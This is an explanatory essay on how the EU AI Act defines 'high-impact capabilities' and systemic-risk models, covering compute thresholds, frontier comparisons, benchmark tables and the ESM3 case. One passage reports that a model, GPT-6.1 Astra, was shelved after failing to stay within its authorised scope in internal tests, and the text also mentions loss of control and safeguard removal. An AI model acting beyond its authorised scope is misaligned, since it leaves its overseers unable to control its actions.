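# High-impact capabilities in the EU AI Act: defining a legal category by the most advanced AI models

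## What does the EU AI Act mean by high-impact capabilities?

The EU Artificial Intelligence Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, is the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence. It entered into force on 1 August 2024, and its duties have begun to apply in stages since. Most of the Act concerns AI systems, meaning finished products with a particular use, and its rules for them are stricter for more dangerous uses. The European Commission's *AI Act* overview lists nine banned practices, including social scoring, and a lower tier of high-risk uses, such as software that sorts job applications.

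Chapter V of the Act covers the models on which companies build such products. These models have no single use by which to judge them, so lawmakers sorted them by how capable they are and put the strictest duties on providers whose models have "high-impact capabilities". (A provider is whoever develops a model, or has one developed, and places it on the EU market under its own name.) The phrase refers to the level of ability of the best models at the time, so the level is not fixed.

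### Models, compute and benchmarks

Under Article 3(63) of the Act, a general-purpose AI model is one that displays significant generality, can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks, and can be built into many different products. The language models behind chatbots are a familiar example, since one model can translate a contract, write code and summarise a medical article. Significant generality can't be measured directly, so the European Commission gives a rule of thumb in its FAQ on the guidelines for providers of these models. A model probably qualifies if its training took more than 10^23 floating-point operations and it can generate language, or turn text into images or video. The Commission allows exceptions in both directions.

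Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. Training repeatedly adjusts the model's internal numbers, called parameters, to improve its outputs, and each adjustment takes a great deal of arithmetic. Compute is measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), each roughly one addition or multiplication of numbers in the format computers use for decimals. The most important figure in the Act is 10^25 FLOP, a one followed by twenty-five zeros. A chip running at a steady 10^15 operations per second would take about 317 years to perform that many, and ten thousand such chips would take about twelve days. In early 2025, the European Commission's question-and-answer document *General-Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* put the cost of a training run this size at tens of millions of euros, based on an estimate by the research organisation Epoch AI.

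Compute measures what goes into a model, so researchers use benchmarks to measure what the model can do. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule. For example, it might consist of a few hundred programming problems with automatic checks, where the score is the share that a model solves. The frontier is the highest level of capability that any model has reached by a given date.

When a definition refers to the most advanced models, the same score can meet it at one time and fall short later. Suppose that in January the best model in the world solves 60 of a benchmark's 100 tasks. A new model that solves 61 in February meets the definition. By December the best model solves 90, so another new model that solves 61 falls well short, even though neither the benchmark nor the law has changed. An absolute threshold of 60 tasks would have included both new models.

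### From the definition to the legal category

Article 3(64) of the EU AI Act, as printed on the European Commission's *Article 3* page, defines high-impact capabilities as those that "match or exceed" a standard, namely "the capabilities recorded in the most advanced general-purpose AI models". The definition consists only of this comparison. It gives no quantity and doesn't refer to any particular skill (such as chemistry, hacking or persuasion) or harm.

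Under Article 3(65), a risk is systemic only if it is "specific to" the high-impact capabilities of general-purpose models. The risk must have a significant impact on the Union market, either through the models' reach or through actual or reasonably foreseeable harm to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. It must also be able to spread at scale along the value chain, from the model into the products that other firms build on it. The words "specific to" make the definition of systemic risk depend on the definition of high-impact capabilities. On a strict reading, a harm that an average model could cause just as easily is not a systemic risk under the Act, however serious it is.

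The European Commission reads the point more loosely. Its questions and answers of early 2025 described systemic risks as risks of large-scale harm from state-of-the-art models "or from other models that have an equivalent impact". Article 3(65) has no wording that corresponds to that last phrase, which seems to come from Article 51. Article 51 uses the definitions to create a legal category, the general-purpose AI model with systemic risk (systemic-risk model for short).

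A model can enter the category by two routes. Under Article 51(1)(a), as quoted on the European Commission's *Article 51* page, a model qualifies if it has high-impact capabilities, as judged with "appropriate technical tools and methodologies, including indicators and benchmarks". This route requires no decision from the Commission. Under Article 51(1)(b), the Commission can designate a model whose capabilities or impact are equivalent to those in point (a), either on its own initiative or after an alert from the scientific panel, a group of independent experts that supports the Commission's AI Office. Annex XIII lists the criteria for designation, which include the number of business and end users, the size or quality of the training data, and the tools the model can access. A model somewhat behind the frontier could therefore still enter the category if it had a very large user base.

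Point (a) would be hard to apply by itself, because it requires an evaluation but does not specify which one. Article 51(2) makes this easier by presuming that a model has high-impact capabilities when its training compute is greater than 10^25 FLOP. The burden of arguing otherwise then falls on the provider. Under Article 51, a lower figure does not prove that a model lacks these capabilities. A model with less training compute could, on the text, still satisfy point (a) by matching the best models in an appropriate evaluation.

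The European Commission's FAQ calls the whole first route the "compute threshold condition" and presents designation as the provision for models that fall below the threshold. That may well be how officials intend to proceed, but it is too narrow as a summary of Article 51(1)(a), which refers to indicators and benchmarks and leaves compute to the article's next paragraph.

Article 51(3) is meant to keep these criteria current. The Commission "shall adopt delegated acts" to amend the thresholds and to supplement benchmarks and indicators, "when necessary, for these thresholds to reflect the state of the art". A delegated act is a measure by which the Commission amends or supplements non-essential parts of a law, using a power granted by that law. The drafting is odd in two places. "Shall" expresses a duty, but the duty arises only "when necessary", and the Commission itself initially decides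 when that is. The paragraph also refers to the thresholds "listed in paragraphs 1 and 2", but paragraph 1 lists none, and the only number in the article is 10^25.

### The reasoning in recital 111

Lawmakers explain this construction in recital 111, part of the Act's numbered preamble. Courts use recitals to interpret the articles of an EU law, but recitals impose no duties of their own. According to the European Commission's *Recital 111* page, systemic risks result from particularly high capabilities, so capability should decide which models belong in the category. The recital also acknowledges that people may understand the full range of a model's capabilities better after it is on the market and deployers have begun to work with it. A duty to find and reduce risks is most useful before then, so lawmakers needed a substitute for capability that can be known earlier.

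The European Commission pointed out in its questions and answers that a training run takes considerable planning, including allocating computing resources in advance, so a provider can know before training ends whether its model will exceed the training compute threshold. Under the recital, the total includes compute used for every activity meant to enhance the model's capabilities before deployment, such as pre-training (the long first phase, on very large amounts of data), synthetic data generation, and fine-tuning (further training on narrower material).

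The lawmakers described compute only as "one of the relevant approximations for model capabilities", based on the state of the art when the Act entered into force. They called the figure of 10^25 an "initial threshold" and expected the Commission to adjust it for more efficient hardware and for algorithmic improvements, which let developers reach the same capability with fewer operations. They also wanted benchmarks used alongside it.

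Under the recital, thresholds, tools and benchmarks should be "strong predictors" of a model's generality, its capabilities and the associated systemic risk. This standard is demanding because a measure can predict one of these well and another poorly. For example, a difficult mathematics benchmark may rank models very well by reasoning ability but reveal little about whether one of them would help someone build a weapon.

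The recital and the article also differ on reach. The recital treats a model's significant impact on the internal market "due to its reach" as a separate ground for systemic risk, alongside high-impact capabilities. Article 51(1)(a) does not mention reach, which can count only through a designation decision under point (b).

### What the category changes for a provider

Article 53, whose consolidated text is on Eduverse's *General-purpose AI models* page, applies to every provider of a general-purpose AI model. Providers must keep technical documentation and give it to the authorities on request. They must tell companies that build on the model what it can and cannot do, adopt a policy for complying with EU copyright law, and publish a summary of the content they used to train the model. Providers outside the EU must also appoint a representative there.

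Article 55 adds duties for systemic-risk models, and they go further into how a company works:

- to evaluate the model with state-of-the-art protocols, including adversarial testing, in which testers deliberately try to make the model misbehave;
- to assess and mitigate systemic risks at Union level, including risks that stem from the model's development;
- to track serious incidents and report them to the AI Office without undue delay;
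- to protect the model and its physical infrastructure with adequate cybersecurity.

Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026) reports that the Commission lists these harms as cyberattacks, loss of control over a model, harmful manipulation of people, threats to fundamental rights, and incidents involving chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear materials.

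Article 53(2) exempts providers from both documentation duties if they release a model under a free and open-source licence and make its parameters, architecture and usage information public. The exemption does not cover systemic-risk models, so an open developer whose model enters that category takes on the duties of Article 55 and also loses its relief from Article 53. The Commission urged caution here because others can more easily circumvent or remove a model's safeguards once it is openly released.

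### Dates, and the amendment of 2026

The classification rule and both sets of duties have applied since 2 August 2025, under Article 113(b) (Future of Life Institute, *Article 51*). Providers of models placed on the market before that date have until 2 August 2027 to comply. The Commission's powers to investigate, order corrections and impose fines began only on 2 August 2026 (Soares, *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*, 2026). It can now evaluate models itself, restrict their access to the market and fine a provider up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million (Stan, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*, 2026).

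The AI Office used the new powers within the month to send its first formal requests for information. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* gives the date as 24 August, while Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* gives 29 August. According to Mondaq, one group of requests concerned the safety and security of models, outside evaluations and monitoring after release. The Commission has not named the recipients, although Executive Vice-President Henna Virkkunen reportedly confirmed that they included developers of some of the world's most advanced models.

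The legislature amended the Act a week before the enforcement powers began, but it did not change the definition of high-impact capabilities. The Digital Omnibus on AI, published in the Official Journal of the European Union as *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) on 24 July 2026 and in force three days later, postponed the rules for high-risk AI systems to December 2027 and August 2028. According to the full list of amendments in the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), the only changes to Article 3 are a reworded definition of a safety component and new definitions for smaller companies. The list contains no amendments to Articles 51 to 55, so these stand as lawmakers wrote them in 2024, including the Article 52 procedure for providers to notify the Commission and contest a classification. The August 2025 starting date also stayed the same.

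The Omnibus restated the rules on delegated acts in Article 97 and kept the Commission's power under Article 51(3). That power lasts five years from 1 August 2024 and renews automatically unless Parliament or the Council objects. Either can also block an individual act within three months of receiving it, and either can extend that period by three months. Even a quick update of the threshold would therefore normally take effect at least three months after the Commission finished work on it.

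### What the text leaves open

Suppose a provider has trained a model with 6 × 10^24 FLOP, which is too little for the presumption to apply, and wants to know whether the model still falls under Article 51(1)(a). The provider has to compare it with "the most advanced" models, but the Act neither names those models nor defines the phrase in Article 3, its list of definitions. The Act also refers to benchmarks without specifying any. If the provider picks a respected benchmark and its model scores two points below the leader, the Act provides no margin for deciding whether that counts as a match. It also sets no date for the comparison, so the provider cannot tell whether to use the best model from the day training ended, the day its own model was released, or today.

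The documents that accompany the Act do not fill these gaps. The Commission states that its guidelines are not legally binding, and only the Court of Justice of the European Union can interpret the Act authoritatively. The Code of Practice is a voluntary rulebook that providers can use to demonstrate compliance. During the drafting, the Commission wrote that the Code should not define the Act's key concepts or update the criteria for systemic risk, and it left those questions to other instruments, including delegated acts. In the consolidated text of 27 July 2026, Article 51 still contains the original 10^25 threshold and no benchmark.

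## Which models count as the most advanced, and at what date?

### Where the phrase came from

The comparison with "the most advanced" models predates its use in the AI Act. In July 2023, a group of AI companies founded the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for safety work. According to Google's *Frontier Model Forum*, members had to develop and deploy frontier models, defined as large-scale models that "exceed the capabilities currently present in the most advanced existing models". Taken literally, this definition excludes every existing model, because even the most advanced one cannot exceed its own capabilities.

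The UK government fixed this problem a few months later, when it set the scope of its summit at Bletchley Park. Its *AI Safety Summit* (2023) defines frontier AI as highly capable general-purpose models that "match or exceed the capabilities present in today's most advanced models", which includes the most advanced models themselves. The government wrote that it had built on definitions from companies and civil society, without naming them, and that it was still working to identify where the frontier was. That uncertainty did little harm, because the definition only had to guide a two-day discussion among about a hundred guests.

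In Brussels the same autumn, negotiators from the Parliament, the Council and the Commission needed terms they could use to impose legal duties. Spain, which held the Council presidency, circulated a paper for the 24 October negotiating round. It proposed extra duties for "very capable foundation models" (roughly, the most capable of what the Act now calls general-purpose AI models), with computing power as the test. The presidency acknowledged in the paper that such models had no widely accepted definition, according to the European AI Forum's *Regulation of Foundation Models / General Purpose AI in the EU AI Act* (2023). The Forum, which represents European AI companies, objected that a fixed computing threshold would need constant updating.

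Google lobbied for a comparison instead. *Considerations regarding a tiered approach for foundation models and general purpose AI* (2023) argued that very capable models differ from other AI systems mainly by performing significantly better across a wide range of tasks. Google wanted the law to name the concept and leave the metrics to codes of conduct, because any indicators fixed in the law would soon be out of date. A relative definition addresses both points because it compares models with one another and its standard changes as they improve.

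By 7 November the presidency was writing about "high-impact" foundation models, according to Akin Gump's *Further Progress on Clarifying Obligations on AI Foundation Models* (2023). The Council of the EU's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2023), a presidency note of 28 November, contains essentially the wording of today's Article 3(64). The UK text is very similar and had been public for at least four weeks by then, so the presidency probably borrowed from it, but the note cites no source for the phrase.

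In that note, the presidency presumed high-impact capabilities above 10^26 FLOP. Within eight days, the *Compromise proposal on general purpose AI models/general purpose AI systems* (2023), a draft of 6 December, had lowered the figure tenfold to 10^25 but kept the definition, including its description of the most advanced models, word for word. Negotiators were also under pressure. On 1 December Stanford CRFM (2023), a university research centre on foundation models, described the talks as stalled, with France, Germany and Italy favouring "mandatory self-regulation". After the deal, the Council of the EU (2023) summarised high-impact models as performing "well above the average", a much easier standard than the level of the best. It would be unwise to read a precise shared intention into the definition.

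The UK wording reappeared, without the word "today's", in May 2024, when sixteen companies signed the UK and Republic of Korea governments' *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024). The commitments cover models that match or exceed the capabilities "present in the most advanced models". The AI Act also omits "today's", and it uses "recorded" where both summit texts use "present".

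### How many models are in the reference set

The reference set is the group of models treated as the most advanced when another model is compared with them. It probably contains several models. Article 3(64) uses the plural "models", but that is only weak evidence. There is better evidence in the Act's presumption that every model above a compute figure has high-impact capabilities, and in its instruction that the Commission publish and update a list of systemic-risk models. Lawmakers would be unlikely to include these provisions if the set held only the world's best model, because a new model would then have to equal the leader to qualify, and usually only one company would have the duties.

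The European Commission also reads the phrase as referring to a group. Paragraph 38 of its *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) treats having high-impact capabilities as equivalent to being "amongst the 'most advanced models'". The same paragraph refers to a level of capabilities beyond which a model qualifies, which suggests a threshold somewhere below the top. The Commission does not say how many models qualify or how far behind the best they can be.

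The summit documents suggest different sizes for the group of most advanced models. The UK government's discussion paper for Bletchley gave as examples the models behind ChatGPT, Claude and Bard, which came from three developers. The sixteen signatories at Seoul included IBM, Naver, Samsung and the Technology Innovation Institute in Abu Dhabi. The UK government's *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East* (2024) describes them as "the most significant AI technology companies around the world". It is unlikely that all sixteen had a model as advanced as the best, but a company can sign for models it hopes to build, so the length of the list is poor evidence of how broadly anyone understood the term.

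Counting a fixed number of top models and counting every model within a set margin of the best can give very different results. Suppose the five best models score 167, 165, 164, 150 and 149 on some index. A top-five rule includes all of them, while a five-point margin includes only the first three. The margin fits the Act's purpose better, because Recital 111 ties systemic risk to particularly high capabilities, and a model can rank fifth without having them. Under a top-five rule, a model could also drop out of the set because a rival released another model as good as the leader, even though its distance from the leader had not changed.

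Only general-purpose models count among the most advanced. This is easy to miss in the Commission's guidelines, which shorten the definition to "the most advanced models" when quoting it. The same guidelines give a chess program and a weather model as examples of models that are not general-purpose if they can do nothing else. So even if a weather model forecasts better than any chatbot, it does not raise the threshold for chatbots.

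### Who has to do the recording

The Act uses "recorded" where the summit texts use "present", so an ability that nobody has observed yet does not count towards the Act's threshold, even if a model has it. The threshold can also rise without any new model, if researchers test an existing leading model more skilfully and document a better result.

The Act does not specify who must record the capabilities of the most advanced models. The European Commission quotes the word "recorded" in its guidelines without explaining it, and omits it from its FAQ, where it restates the test as capabilities that match or exceed "those of the most advanced models".

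On the narrowest reading, only an official record of capabilities would count. But the Act creates no public register of them, and the Commission must publish a list of models but need not include scores. The AI Office can request technical documentation from providers, including evaluation results, so it may come to hold the best records anywhere. Much of that material is confidential, so a threshold based on it would bind companies that had no way of knowing where it was.

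Developers themselves publish most of the scores for their models, so it matters whether unverified scores count. Paragraph 35 of the guidelines gives some support for counting them. In it, the European Commission tells providers that contest their classification to submit benchmark results for their own models, and accepts forecasts "based on scaling analyses", meaning extrapolations from how performance has grown with model size, data and compute. If the Commission accepts a company's own forecast for the model under assessment, it is hard to find a reason in the text to reject another company's measured result for a reference model.

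The main objection is that neither a developer nor its rivals have a commercial reason to correct an inflated score. The developer publishes scores partly to sell its model, so it benefits from a high one. Its rivals benefit too, because the more capable the leading models appear, the easier it is for a rival to argue that its own model falls short of them.

Article 51(1)(a) calls for "appropriate technical tools and methodologies", and the most defensible reading applies this requirement both to the model being classified and to the models it is compared with. A developer's score would then count if the developer had described the test well enough for others to repeat it, but a bare number in a launch announcement would not. The Commission's standard of proof also favours this reading. Under paragraphs 34 and 37, the provider bears the burden of producing evidence against the presumption.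 Its arguments must be substantiated enough to call the presumption "manifestly" into question, and someone else's unexplained figure would be weak support for them.

Some evidence of a model's capabilities can be checked with little trust in whoever produced it. In October 2026, OpenAI published 722 mathematics manuscripts written by a model it had not released, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI publishes 722 maths papers written by a model it has not released* (2026). Many came with proofs in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step, so anyone can confirm those results without access to the model. The manuscripts without such proofs are weaker evidence, and OpenAI itself warned that they might contain errors.

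### Models held back, restricted or sold outside the EU

Whether a model belongs in the reference set before it is placed on the market depends mainly on Article 3(63), which defines a general-purpose AI model. The article excludes models "used for research, development or prototyping activities before they are placed on the market". A model at that stage is not a general-purpose AI model under the Act, so it can't be one of the most advanced ones.

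GPT-6.1 Astra is the clearest recent case. OpenAI shelved its planned public release after the model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope in internal tests, as Reuters reported in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026). The exclusion applies if OpenAI only studies the model, but may not apply if the company uses it in its operations. The European Commission considers that placing on the market can include internal use in processes that are essential for providing a product or service to others, or that affect people's rights in the Union. A shelved model that helped to run a company's paid services could meet that description even if nobody outside the company used it.

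The exclusion is also in tension with other parts of the guidelines. The European Commission considers a model's lifecycle to begin at the start of its large pre-training run, and expects providers to notify the Commission before that run if they foresee crossing the compute threshold. Some of the Act's rules therefore apply long before a model reaches the market. However, these rules impose duties on the model's own provider, and using an unfinished model as a standard for other companies would go further.

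The Act's purpose weighs against counting secret models. Each stronger model in the reference set raises the threshold, making it easier for weaker models to fall outside the category. If secret models counted, a company could exempt its flagship from the Article 55 duties by training a much better model and not releasing it. The public would then use the most capable model on sale with none of the protections that lawmakers intended for such models.

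Restricted release is easier to judge because Article 3(10) sets no minimum number of customers. Under that article, a company makes a model available when it commercially supplies the model to users or distributors in the Union, even free of charge. OpenAI began rolling out GPT-6 Astra to a limited set of organisations in September 2026, according to its announcement *GPT-6 Astra* (2026). Google restricted initial access to Gemini 4 Argon later that month, as Business Today reported in *Gemini 4 Argon is built for longer work tasks* (2026). One commercial customer in the EU would be enough to place either model on the market.

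Choosing a reference is harder when a developer sells different versions of one model. The public version of GPT-6 Astra refuses advanced requests about hacking, while selected users get a version with fewer restrictions. If the public version is the reference, the model's recorded hacking capability will look low. Under paragraph 40 of the guidelines, a provider can't avoid classification by pointing to safeguards, because the Commission considers that the underlying risk remains. By the same reasoning, reference models would also be tested without their safeguards. Otherwise, a new model tested without restrictions would look more advanced than it is, because the leading models it was compared with had been restricted.

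Models sold only outside the EU may also count among the most advanced. "Placing on the market" in the Act means the Union market, so a model on sale in the United States or China may never have been placed on it. However, the Article 3(63) exclusion for research and prototyping does not fit such a model, because its customers use it for ordinary work. Article 3(64) contains no territorial limit, and Article 51(3) refers to the state of the art, which is normally a worldwide standard.

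The Act's text favours a worldwide set of models, but its purpose, as with secret models, supports a different reading, because systemic risk under Article 3(65) concerns the Union market. If the leading developers stayed away from Europe, the best models available there might all fall below a threshold set by models offered only elsewhere. The guidelines' section on classification does not address this problem. If it arose, the Commission could still try to designate individual models under Article 51(1)(b).

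### Which day's frontier

The choice of date can matter more than any of this. Epoch AI combines results from many benchmarks into a single score for each model, called the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). Suppose a company finishes a model in October 2026, and the model scores 145. The table compares that score with the best score on four dates, using figures from Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* and its page *GPT-6 Astra* (2026).

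| Date of the frontier | Best ECI score | The model at 145 |
|---|---|---|
| June 2024, when the EU adopted the Act | about 130 | about 15 points above |
| December 2024 | 142 (o1) | about 3 points above |
| August 2025, when the duties began to apply | 150 (GPT-5) | about 5 points below |
| September 2026 | 167 (GPT-6 Astra) | about 22 points below |

The model is more than a year and a half behind the frontier of September 2026, based on the pace of about 14 points a year that Epoch AI has found since September 2024. No plausible margin would give the same result for the first and last rows.

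One argument for the adoption date is that "recorded" is a past participle, so it could mean capabilities already on record when the legislature acted. This reading would give companies a fixed level of capability to measure against. It is also compatible with the duty to update the compute threshold, which would have to fall as algorithms improve even if the level stayed the same. The words "state of the art" in Article 51(3) are harder to reconcile with a fixed level. The European Commission rejects this reading in paragraph 38, where it expects the level to change as capabilities increase and risks evolve.

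An early draft gives some support to using the date of release. In its November 2023 note, the Council of the EU justified the category on the ground that a model's outputs "may not be known and understood at the moment of its development and release". On that reasoning, a model should be judged by whether its capabilities are new when people first gain access to it. The Act does not include the Council's sentence, so it has limited weight.

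Under paragraph 39 of its guidelines, the Commission instead considers whether the model is among the most advanced "at the time of notification". A provider must notify within two weeks of meeting the threshold or learning that its model will meet it, and the Commission expects providers to estimate their compute before pre-training starts. The comparison can therefore come long before release. For example, a company planning a training run might forecast a final score equal to today's best. If it releases the model nine months later, the best score will be about ten points higher at the same pace of progress, but the model will still count as matching the most advanced models on the Commission's date.

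Using the notification date gives providers less reason to delay than using the date on which officials decide. If the decision date counted, every month of delay would help the provider, since rivals would keep improving while officials reviewed the case. A provider gains little by waiting to notify, because the frontier moves only about half a point in two weeks.

The guidelines leave a gap for models below the 10^25 FLOP threshold. Paragraph 39 concerns providers that have notified and want to rebut the presumption. According to a footnote, until the Commission adopts a delegated act, only the 10^25 threshold and a related threshold for modified models trigger notification. A provider whose model reaches the frontier on 6 × 10^24 FLOP therefore does not have to notify, so there is no "time of notification" for that model. Under paragraph 27, a model is classified when it meets the condition,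 which implies comparing it with the most advanced models at that moment. On this reading, the first date to check is when the model acquires the relevant capabilities, usually near the end of training. This does not settle whether the model keeps its status after others overtake it.

If the model at 145 acquired its capabilities in October 2026, the last row of the table applies under both of the Commission's passages. The model would then have high-impact capabilities only if the permitted margin were at least 22 points.

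### Is the definition circular?

The definition of high-impact capabilities seems circular, because a provider can tell whether its model has them only by comparing it with the most advanced models, which are presumably the ones that have them.

A surveyor can find the tallest buildings in a city by measuring them all and sorting the results, without knowing in advance which ones are tallest. The same method works for AI models if everyone accepts a common scale. The UK government followed this order in 2023, when it defined the frontier before trying to locate it. The AI Act has no such scale, so two people can apply its definition correctly and produce different sets of reference models.

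The Commission's paragraph 38 creates another difficulty by making the two halves of the definition equivalent. If every model with high-impact capabilities is also among the most advanced, then each model that qualifies joins the set against which the next one is measured. Suppose a model matches another when it scores within five points of it. The best model scores 167, so a model at 162 qualifies and joins the set. Models at 157, 152 and 147 then qualify in turn, each by matching the one before it. The model at 145 also qualifies because it matches the one at 147, although it trails the best model by 22 points. Measuring every candidate against the single best score would prevent this, as would an official list of reference models for a given date.

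In paragraph 39, the European Commission says it will consider how far a model's training compute indicates that the model is among the most advanced, and by how much that compute exceeds 10^25 FLOP. This gives officials a starting point that isn't circular, since they can count operations without ranking models. It also means that when a provider tries to rebut a presumption based on compute, the Commission will weigh the same compute against the rebuttal.

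## What does it take to match or exceed the most advanced models?

After officials agree which models lead and on what date, they must still decide what counts as matching them. Developers do not improve all of a model's capabilities at the same pace. The table shows scores (in per cent) for six models from three companies, taken from *GPT-6 Astra*, OpenAI's launch announcement of September 2026.

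| Benchmark | GPT-6 Astra | Claude Fable 5.1 | Claude Opus 5 | Claude Fable 5 | GPT-5.6 Sol | Gemini 3.8 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam, with tools | 57.2 | 65.0 | 63.6 | 63.8 | – | – |
| Terminal-Bench 4.0 | 57.9 | 55.8 | 52.6 | 44.5 | 37.3 | 19.1 |
| DeepSWE v1.1 | 74.1 | 67.4 | 73.7 | 69.9 | 72.7 | 73.8 |
| FrontierMath Tier 4 | 97.6 | 87.8 | 73.2 | 87.8 | 83.0 | – |
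| ExploitGym | 42.4 | 30.4 | 22.0 | 28.4 | 30.3 | – |

Humanity's Last Exam consists of very difficult academic questions. In Terminal-Bench, a model completes tasks by typing commands on a computer. DeepSWE covers software engineering, FrontierMath Tier 4 covers research-level mathematics, and ExploitGym tests whether a model can turn known software flaws into working attacks. The ExploitGym results for the two Fable models come from Mythos, which is Fable with fewer safeguards.

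Astra has the highest score in four of the five rows but is 7.8 points behind Fable 5.1 on Humanity's Last Exam. Gemini 3.8 Flash comes within 0.3 points of Astra on DeepSWE but completes only a third as many Terminal-Bench tasks. Article 3(64) refers to "the capabilities" of the most advanced models and gives no rule for a model that equals them in some areas and trails in others.

### Four possible tests

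Call the highest score that any leading model has reached on a capability the record for that capability. There are at least four ways to decide whether another model matches the leaders:

- the every-capability test: the model at least equals the record on every capability;
- the combined-score test: a weighted average of the model's scores at least equals the highest such average among the leading models;
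- the single-capability test: the model at least equals the record on one capability or more;
- the risk-capability test: the model at least equals the record on the capabilities that could cause serious harm, however it performs on the rest.

The every-capability test is closest to the literal wording, since "the capabilities" most naturally means all of them, but it would leave the category empty. Astra falls short of the top score on Humanity's Last Exam, and the other five models fall short on Terminal-Bench, among other benchmarks. The test requires a model to match the best score on every benchmark, and those scores come from different models. Adding a model to the reference set can raise these scores but never lower them.

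A milder version would require a model to score at least as high as just one leading model on every benchmark. Comparing each of six models with the other five gives 30 comparisons, and only two meet this standard on the capability benchmarks where OpenAI lists both models. In those two, Astra equals or beats GPT-5.6 Sol and Gemini 3.8 Flash. Fable 5.1 doesn't match even its earlier version, Fable 5, because it scores 2.5 points lower on DeepSWE.

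One of those two successes disappears when more benchmarks are considered. Artificial Analysis (2026), a company that runs its own model tests, found Astra about 45 Elo points below Sol on GDPval-AA, which measures economically valuable work. Elo ratings are based on head-to-head comparisons. The Court of Justice generally avoids interpretations that deprive a provision of its effect, so it would be unlikely to adopt a test that the best models in the world fail when compared with one another.

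### Combined scores

A combined score always produces a ranking, and at least one model always passes. It also suits Recital 111, which is about a model's general level of capability. The Joint Research Centre, the Commission's in-house science service, has proposed such a score.

The ranking depends on what goes into the score. On the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, as OpenAI reports it, Fable 5.1 leads with 65.7 and Astra comes fourth of the six models with 61.2. On the Epoch Capabilities Index, Astra ranked first in the world that same month. Both indices combine many benchmarks and are reasonable attempts to measure general capability.

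Which of two models ranks higher can depend on which benchmarks are averaged, even when the models stay the same and the testing is free of errors. Fable 5.1 averages 60.4 on Humanity's Last Exam and Terminal-Bench 4.0, while Astra averages 57.6. If Terminal-Bench Science, which covers scientific work, replaces Terminal-Bench 4.0, Astra leads by 60.9 to 58.8.

An average also lets a weakness cancel out a strength. A model could be the best at hacking and still fall well short overall because it writes poor prose and knows little history. This is a serious defect if the category is meant to find models that could cause large-scale harm.

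Counting the companies a test would cover is a rough way to check it. The independent experts who chaired the drafting of the Code of Practice's safety chapter assumed that only about 5 to 15 providers would have the systemic-risk duties, according to a statement reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*. They reasoned that matching or exceeding the most advanced models is the core of the Act's definition. Their assumption has no legal force, but it suggests using a combined score with a generous margin. Even a margin of seven points on the Artificial Analysis index, which would include all six models in the table, would cover only the three companies that make them.

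### One capability is enough: the case of ESM3

On OpenAI's figures, Astra and Fable 5.1 pass the single-capability test easily, and Fable 5 passes because it has the best score on FrontierCode, another coding benchmark. With a margin of one point, all six models pass. That result is sensible for these six, but much weaker models would also pass.

If matching the record on any one benchmark were enough, a mediocre model could qualify by luck. Suppose it has a 5% chance of equalling the record on each benchmark. Across 30 independent benchmarks, it has a 1 − 0.95^30, or about 79%, chance of doing so at least once. The result also depends on how finely evaluators divide capabilities, since a model that trails in translation generally might lead in translating Estonian contracts.

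Specialised models are the hardest cases for this reading. EvolutionaryScale's ESM3 is a family of models for designing proteins. Given partial information about a protein's amino acid sequence, three-dimensional structure or function, the model predicts the rest. It may well do this better than any chatbot. If so, and if protein design counts as one capability, ESM3 could pass the single-capability test, but it would fail a combined-score test that relied on written questions because it cannot read them.

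In *The Case for ESM3 as a General-Purpose AI Model with Systemic Risk*, Qureshi, Griffith and colleagues (2026) argue that the category should include the biological model ESM3. They divide a biological attack into seven steps and judge that ESM3 could make four of them easier. They acknowledge that these judgements are subjective and not based on measurements, and they cite other researchers who think today's biological models are unlikely to add much real-world risk.

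Qureshi and colleagues start their legal argument from Recital 98 of the Act, under which a model with at least a billion parameters should count as significantly general if its developer trained it on a large amount of data using self-supervision at scale. In self-supervised training, a model learns by predicting hidden parts of its data. The smallest version of ESM3 has 1.4 billion parameters, and the family performs several tasks, including generating new proteins and predicting their structure. The designation criteria in Annex XIII also mention biological sequences as a type of input and output. The researchers therefore conclude that the Commission could read "general-purpose" broadly and then designate ESM3 under Article 51(1)(b).

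All these tasks concern proteins, which is a reason to doubt that ESM3 is a general-purpose model. Recital 99's typical examples of flexible models handle text, audio, images or video. The Commission's rule of thumb depends largely on language because, according to the guidelines, language gives a model a wide range of capabilities. The guidelines also exclude models trained specifically to represent physical systems, a description that nearly fits ESM3. Designation would not solve this problem, since both routes in Article 51 apply only to general-purpose models.

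The training compute figure is also doubtful. Qureshi and colleagues attribute 1.07 × 10^24 FLOP to the smallest version, trained on 771 billion tokens (small units of data). A common estimate for models of this type is six operations per parameter per token, which gives only about 6.5 × 10^21 FLOP for one pass through that data. The published figure fits the largest version, with 98 billion parameters, much better. The paper's risk analysis concentrates on the smallest version, which is the one anyone can download, but that version probably falls below even the 10^23 FLOP in the Commission's rule of thumb for general-purpose models.

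Despite their paper's title, Qureshi and colleagues conclude that the Act does not meaningfully regulate ESM3 at present, which seems right. They want the Commission to designate the model and revise the guidelines, and also suggest amending Article 51 so that a model could enter the category without being general-purpose. Only the amendment would directly address the objection. Under the current Act, the general-purpose requirement excludes most models with a single extraordinary skill, whichever test of matching applies.

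### Counting only dangerous capabilities

The risk-capability test follows from the purpose of the category and from Article 3(65), which ties systemic risk to high-impact capabilities. It would assess how much a model could help someone planning an attack and disregard the model's scores on history tests.

In hacking, Astra is clearly ahead on the published scores. It leads by 12 points on ExploitGym and scores 88.0% against Sol's 55.9% on SRE-Bench, which involves working out how a program functions without seeing its source code. Under a strict comparison, Astra would therefore be the only model with high-impact capabilities in hacking. Sol would not qualify, even though OpenAI described it as its previous frontier model for such work.

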